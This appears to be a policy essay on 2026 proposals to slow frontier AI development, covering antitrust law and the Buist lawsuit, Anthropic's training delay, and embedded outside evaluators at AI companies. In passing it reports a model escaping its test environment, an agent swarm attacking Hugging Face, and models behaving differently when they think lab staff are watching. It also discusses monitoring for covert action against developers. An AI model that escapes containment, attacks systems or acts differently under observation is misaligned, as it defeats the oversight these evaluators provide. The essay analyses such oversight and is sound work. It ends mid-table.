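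The employees' call for a slowdown followed in July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). A letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website asked developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). By 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

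The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He now argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

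Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was legally difficult and would need government support.

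Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Altman also agreed, and on 14 September he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. A day later his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit, which Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

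### Delays that companies chose for themselves

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the seven weeks a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

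Outsiders can't directly check the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's prospectus. According to the same post, the company had already told investors there in October that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement in the prospectus could expose it to liability. So Anthropic probably did move a date. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and the delay doesn't rule that out.

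A genuine delay of six weeks would still leave development much faster than it was in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, what used to be a year's progress takes 26 weeks, or 32 with the full delay, which is still about 1.6 times the old pace. The company would probably lose less than six weeks of progress, since it can keep improving the models it already has.

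Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

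*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The estimates come from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

The gain is modest because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as its predecessor did. In a wait of w days, the old model does work that the new one could have done in w/m days, so the wait delays research by w(1 − 1/m) days. If m is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days and a 14-day wait by fewer than five. Each new generation adds another delay, which is presumably why the forecast delays are longer than a single wait. By this formula, the rule slows development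 most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to study it.

Other companies' records are mixed. In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It was releasing new models again by mid-November. Google has shown no visible sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The source is partisan, but TecAdmin gives matching dates for two of the models. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 in November, but it has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

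Release dates reveal little about current training, so Google could have slowed down in private. But its rivals cannot respond to a slowdown they can't see.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff must therefore show that an agreement existed before a court will consider whether it did harm. If Anthropic delays a model for its own reasons, and OpenAI reads the news and delays one too, they have acted in parallel without necessarily agreeing on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot rest on parallel conduct alone and must include facts that suggest an agreement.

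The distinction matters because developers slow down for many reasons. OpenAI stopped training after its own models misbehaved, and Anthropic says it wanted better security. SpaceXAI rents Anthropic computing capacity that it might have used for training, which makes commercial sense even without an agreement to slow down.

If competitors have made an agreement, a court usually judges it under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, without considering justifications. The standard example is an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause has much the same form, since rival companies would be promising one another to hold back their products. A court that regarded the pause as an output restriction would condemn it without considering whether the danger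 was real.

The Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it called limits on output a classic per se offence. But it applied the rule of reason to a restriction on televised college football, because teams cannot offer a league without agreeing on some things. AI developers would struggle to use that argument, since they already sell competing models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

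Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The argument for pacing AI development is roughly the same, since it holds that competition makes companies develop AI faster than they can make it safe.

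Felstead sees some room to distinguish the two cases. The risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, so a court might be more lenient towards a pause that begins only after a failed safety test and that outsiders monitor. That seems plausible for a narrow arrangement, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government does not sue.

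Making a pause work also conflicts with keeping it lawful. Rivals will believe in a pause if it has explicit commitments, notification duties, monitoring and consequences for cheating, but these features are also evidence in court of an agreement and its terms. An informal understanding would be harder to prove, though companies could break it more easily.

### The case of *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September four consumers brought a class action in a federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The suit was still at the complaint stage when Stan wrote about it two days later.

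The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' response as acceptance, and they cite Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work as confirmation. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs argue that this shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows they intended to go ahead anyway.

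They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to under *Professional Engineers*, because good motives are unlikely to excuse an agreement to slow down.

But the evidence of an agreement looks thin. Amodei's only unconditional promise was about the evaluators, and it doesn't limit speed. His proposal to limit speed depended on government support, which makes it an odd offer. A careful company would also ask for legal permission if it had agreed to nothing. And American law generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would restrict competition, so their joint calls for regulation would be of limited use to the plaintiffs.

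Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, because it concerns actual contacts between competitors that began before the essay appeared. If the companies discussed when to train or release models, the case becomes much stronger, whereas exchanging information about attacks or testing methods would be ordinary safety work. The plaintiffs would need internal documents to find out which it was. The evidence against SpaceXAI is weaker still, since a public post agreeing with a competitor falls well short of a commitment.

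The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving damages. They filed six days after the essay, and Anthropic released a new flagship model four days after that. Google's autumn releases don't look like those of a company that had promised to hold back. These releases would not be a complete defence, because an agreement can be illegal even if its members cheat on it. But consumers who want compensation have to show that they paid more or received less, and it is hard to put a price on an improvement that might otherwise have arrived six weeks earlier.

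### What enforcers have said

Four current and former antitrust officials responded within ten days of Amodei's essay, and Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, collected their remarks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. He offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was more suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the leading companies might be trying to keep competitors out.

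Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. He also said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

These officials agree more about exemptions than about pacing. In the remarks Mondaq quotes, none of them gives competitors permission to decide together how fast to develop AI. Kanter's assurance is about safety work in general, and a developer that relied on it to set a joint release schedule would take a considerable risk.

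Woodward mentioned a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by properly sharing technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack or defensive measures. Such information helps companies protect themselves without revealing their prices, output or plans.

Release timing is different because companies compete on it. Suppose one developer tells another that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards. The second can fix its own model and still release it whenever it likes. If the first instead says that it will hold its next model until March, the second learns that it can also wait until then without losing customers. Mondaq groups discussions of capabilities, training investment and the pace of innovation with release timing. The 2014 statement is therefore a good model for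 warnings between rivals, but it offers little support for a joint slowdown.

### Ways to make a pause lawful

The most developed proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet defined safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, which differ in what obliges a company to stop.

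| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own judgement and public pressure | Low | A company that pauses alone may fall behind |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, possibly illegal per se | The terms of the promise are evidence for a plaintiff |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor who tests everyone's models | Intermediate | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
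| Legal duty | A statute | Mostly disappears | Congress has to pass it |

The shared auditor is an attractive compromise because the developers make no direct promises to each other. Felstead considers it easier to defend than an open agreement, but notes that the separate contracts together still work like a restraint among competitors. The auditor's independence would help show that safety determined the outcome, though a court might still ask why one company's failure should stop another's product.

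Felstead wants the Justice Department and the FTC to explain in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several commenters have asked for protection for safety work. The agencies could issue guidelines quickly and revise them as the technology changes. A company could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Neither the guidelines nor a letter would bind private plaintiffs such as the consumers in *Buist*, although a court might find the agencies' view persuasive.

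In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, the most common answer was that AI companies should have no exemption from antitrust law but that guidance would be useful. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not say how many experts answered, so the survey is only rough evidence of what antitrust experts think.

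Only Congress could grant an exemption, which would give companies more certainty than guidance could. But it would only permit them to cooperate, not require it. If Google preferred not to slow down, an exemption would not stop it, and the companies that had slowed down would soon have to reconsider.

Legislation that binds every developer deals with both problems. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, and it knows that they have to obey the same law. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei chose it in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Besides the waiting period, he proposes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Both parts of this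 programme are fairly safe under antitrust law, because Anthropic decided on the delay by itself and is asking Congress for the rest.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day, relies more on the companies. They propose that frontier developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that rise as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring this with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and other tests. Diario TI notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role and does not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. It also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step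 reasoning.

OpenAI's plan is also more exposed to antitrust law than Anthropic's. A ceiling on capability limits the quality of what companies sell. If competitors set it by agreement, a plaintiff could describe it in much the same terms as the alleged pact in *Buist*. The plan would carry less antitrust risk if a government adopted the limits as law.

Some politicians want a stricter law than either company does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

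### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In August, before the first pacing essay, the investor David Sacks argued that Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap in competition with China (Fortune, 2026). Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about the second essay. He argued that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

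Anthropic's reply is mostly in the details of its proposals. The framework it published in June would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). Start-ups would be exempt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as its framework. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

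These positions are some evidence against the charge, since a company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for a single weak federal law and a shield from lawsuits. But the size thresholds only partly address the objection, because compliance has fixed costs. A testing programme costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company that had just reached $500 million, but about 0.03% at Anthropic, based on the annual revenue rate of $68 billion it reached in the third quarter. The burden would be heaviest for a start-up trying to become a frontier developer, which is the competitor an incumbent would most like to discourage.

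If the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, it holds back the leader and lets followers catch up. Rules that make every developer prove safety before reaching a given level of capability are easier for the leaders to capture, because they may already have passed that level when the rules take effect. The charge of capture is therefore stronger against some of the five principles than against others. It is strongest against an antitrust exemption, which would let the incumbents set the pace without any duty to the public.

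### How far the plan depends on few developers

Voluntary coordination depends heavily on how many companies lead. Lehane named only three, and a group that small can negotiate in one room. The repeated-game condition also implies that promises are easier to keep in a small group. But when only three companies lead, any one that stays out can take the lead by itself. By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described the downsides of their restraint, while Google's new models were competing for first place.

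Concentration makes a private agreement to slow down more practical but harder to defend in court. Under the rule of reason, courts consider how much of the market the parties control. Three developers among thirty could agree to slow down without much effect on customers, so a court would have less reason to object, but the agreement would hardly slow AI down. If the three were the only frontier developers, their agreement could work, but it would restrain competition for the same reason. This legal risk is a good argument for legislation, which is also easier to enforce when there are few developers, because inspectors can watch a handful of companies far more closely than a hundred.

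An American law would still not cover developers abroad, which limits how much time it could gain. Suppose American and Chinese developers normally progress at the same speed, with the Americans G months ahead. If the Americans slow to a fraction r of that speed and the Chinese do not slow down, the lead lasts G/(1 − r) months. During that time the Americans give up a fraction 1 − r of their usual progress, so the total delay is G months, however severe the slowdown. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, they could usually delay the frontier by at most 6 to 12 months before losing the lead, and only the top of that range reaches the year or two he wants.

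American developers can slow down for longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, or if export controls hold them back. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

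## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei's plan for a slowdown began with embedded evaluators, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had set up quite different arrangements, and the companies that signed the Accord were weeks away from a deadline for hiring outside auditors.

Outside evaluators had mostly worked with less access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or access commitments. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, and answered some questions about its safety claims. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications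 and legal staff had to approve its post. An evaluator in that position can measure how a finished model performs, but it has to rely on the company's account of what went wrong in training and what the company is building next.

OpenAI tried a closer arrangement that summer. For three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, studied its system for monitoring AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

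### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that, within those limits, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

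Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. That discretion could matter because a new architecture may affect safety as well as performance, for example by making a model's reasoning harder to read. METR also guards against leaks by keeping the embedded team's work even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed inside the organisation.

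Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

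METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in tier 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, and has begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. New partners have fewer rights until they show that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

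Anthropic can stop a tier 1 evaluator from publishing a finding that a safeguard does not work, so a favourable tier 1 report is closer to disclosure than to verification. Starting new evaluators at tier 1 may be reasonable, but outsiders should give their reports less weight than METR's.

### Control over publication

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text, which could embarrass Anthropic but would not restore the passage.

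METR has sometimes used such freedom. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Two months later, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic risk report, on the use of AI in research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem, in METR's view, was that a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic kept working with METR after both reviews and then gave it more access, which is modest evidence that criticism does not end the relationship.

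The negotiations were less smooth than the announcement suggested. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

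Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October, a week before the announcement. The final terms are therefore some evidence that evaluators can bargain successfully, at least when a company has already made a public promise.

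On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet much of the request for openness about redactions. It is less clear whether METR can interview Anthropic's staff in private or how quickly Anthropic must clear a report. Speed matters because the lead changes often, and a report held in review for two months may describe a model that others have already overtaken.

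More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation, according to the Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. Even the best current contract lets the developer choose a different evaluator next time.

### What deep access has revealed

Up to 5 November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report labelled as the embedded team's work. The closest substitute is the report METR published that day on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR had unusually deep access. Over 11 weeks, its researchers interviewed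 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

The doubling in pace that METR reported appears in those scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Three of the models had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have claimed that the overall pace had not changed. He adds that METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration. Inside access let the evaluators learn something that better tests of released models probably would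 not have shown them.

Readers could check much less of this for themselves. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. In a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. METR also admitted that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

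McCandlish conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot". He explained that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That argument is fair, though it also suits the company. A rival deciding whether to slow down mainly needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and the report included that information without explaining how to catch up. The redactions were a bigger problem for judging how dangerous the acceleration is. According to thezvi, they covered METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

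The report also came out quickly, only a week after METR's assessment ended on 29 October. Regular reports of this kind would considerably shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A team with similar access could also confirm whether Anthropic holds back pretraining until January.

### OpenAI's narrower programme

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The terms come mainly from the companies' announcements, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length.

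| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
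| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help fix faults in models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to provide unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where an assessment needs them. Apollo also has more freedom than evaluators had in the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

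But this is well short of employee-like access. OpenAI decides which employees the assessors may talk to, and none of the assessors can read its internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

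Employees also have a recent reason for caution. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. As a fired employee, he is not a neutral witness, but the published terms support his description.

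OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's footnote confirms the narrower scope.

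OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, though it could still do so by expanding the pilots. The bigger problem for a joint slowdown is that, as thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's rivals could read every report from these projects and still not know whether it had slowed down.

### Money, selection and closeness

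Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to this standard. It is funded by donations, accepts no payment for its assessments, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to models and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR would lose some of its ability to do research.

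In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this shaped the pilot. It gave participants a "silent exit" option, which presumably let them withdraw without public notice. It also objected to relatively few redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its admission is better evidence of dependence than its critics' complaints.

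David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, and other critics argue that METR is not really independent because it comes from the same AI safety movement as many people at Anthropic. Shared beliefs could make METR too trusting of Anthropic's staff. But people in that movement are also unusually worried about AI, which may be why METR looks for dangers that an ordinary auditor would miss. Its unfavourable review in May suggests that sympathy has not made it lenient, at least in public.

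The commercial relationships are more conventional. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase of their work, and each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic says a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the founders of other evaluators may not want to offend a company that could make them a similar offer.

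Evaluators who work inside a company may also befriend its staff and find it harder to criticise them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, raises this worry about auditors with a desk and a badge. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless as none. Rotating evaluators might limit the friendships, but each new one would have to learn how the company works from scratch.

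### How much six people can check

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He told Global Security Mag that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that their findings would cover only what they had time to examine. Chiodo would want an auditor for every kind of role on the development team. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

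Whether six is enough depends on what they are looking for. Suppose a team can read a random 5% of a laboratory's records. If a problem leaves traces in k separate records, the team will come across at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95^k.

A small team that reads a random 5% of the records has a 95% chance of finding at least one trace of a problem that left 60 traces, and a 64% chance if it left 20, but only a 5% chance if the problem appears in a single record. The team could find widespread carelessness fairly reliably and still miss one serious decision that few people wrote about. It can do much better than random sampling if employees tell it where to look, so limits on conversations, such as OpenAI's, may hinder it more than limits on documents.

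AI can do some of the reading. The researchers who investigated the July breach had too much material to analyze themselves, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, but they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

An embedded evaluator who tests a model through a company account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. In August, Transluce found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and that their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person.

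### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so examiners work on the premises to spot dangerous practices early.

METR resembles bank examiners in its access and daily presence, but their powers are very different. Bank examiners have a legal right to the bank's records, and the public authority they work for can order changes or impose fines. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order it to do anything. METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential. METR needs the right to publish more than they do because publicity is its only sanction. Krell adds that examination teams at large banks are bigger, rotate their staff, and follow procedures established over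 decades.

Even legal power does not guarantee action. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had noticed some of the bank's weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator inside an AI company could fail in the same way if nobody has decided in advance what should happen after a bad finding.

### The Accord and binding law

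The Accord commits all six signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, to outside review. It gives few details about how to carry out the reviews. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By then it is also to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor its models' alignment and stop the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

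This order is a little odd, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. The standards are also internal, so two companies could presumably both pass their audits while following different rules. A rival would then learn from an auditor's approval that a company had followed its own rules, but not how strict those rules were.

OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. These assessments are much more informative than a check that certain procedures exist. But the Accord has no penalty for a company that hires a weak auditor or ignores a strong one. A listed company could face claims if it misled investors about its audits, but the penalty would be for the false statement, not the weak audit.

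Binding rules can settle who chooses the auditor and what happens after a failure. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission decide both for general-purpose models. An early 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 instead proposed private certification bodies under state supervision.

| Scheme | Companies it covers | Who chooses the examiner | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
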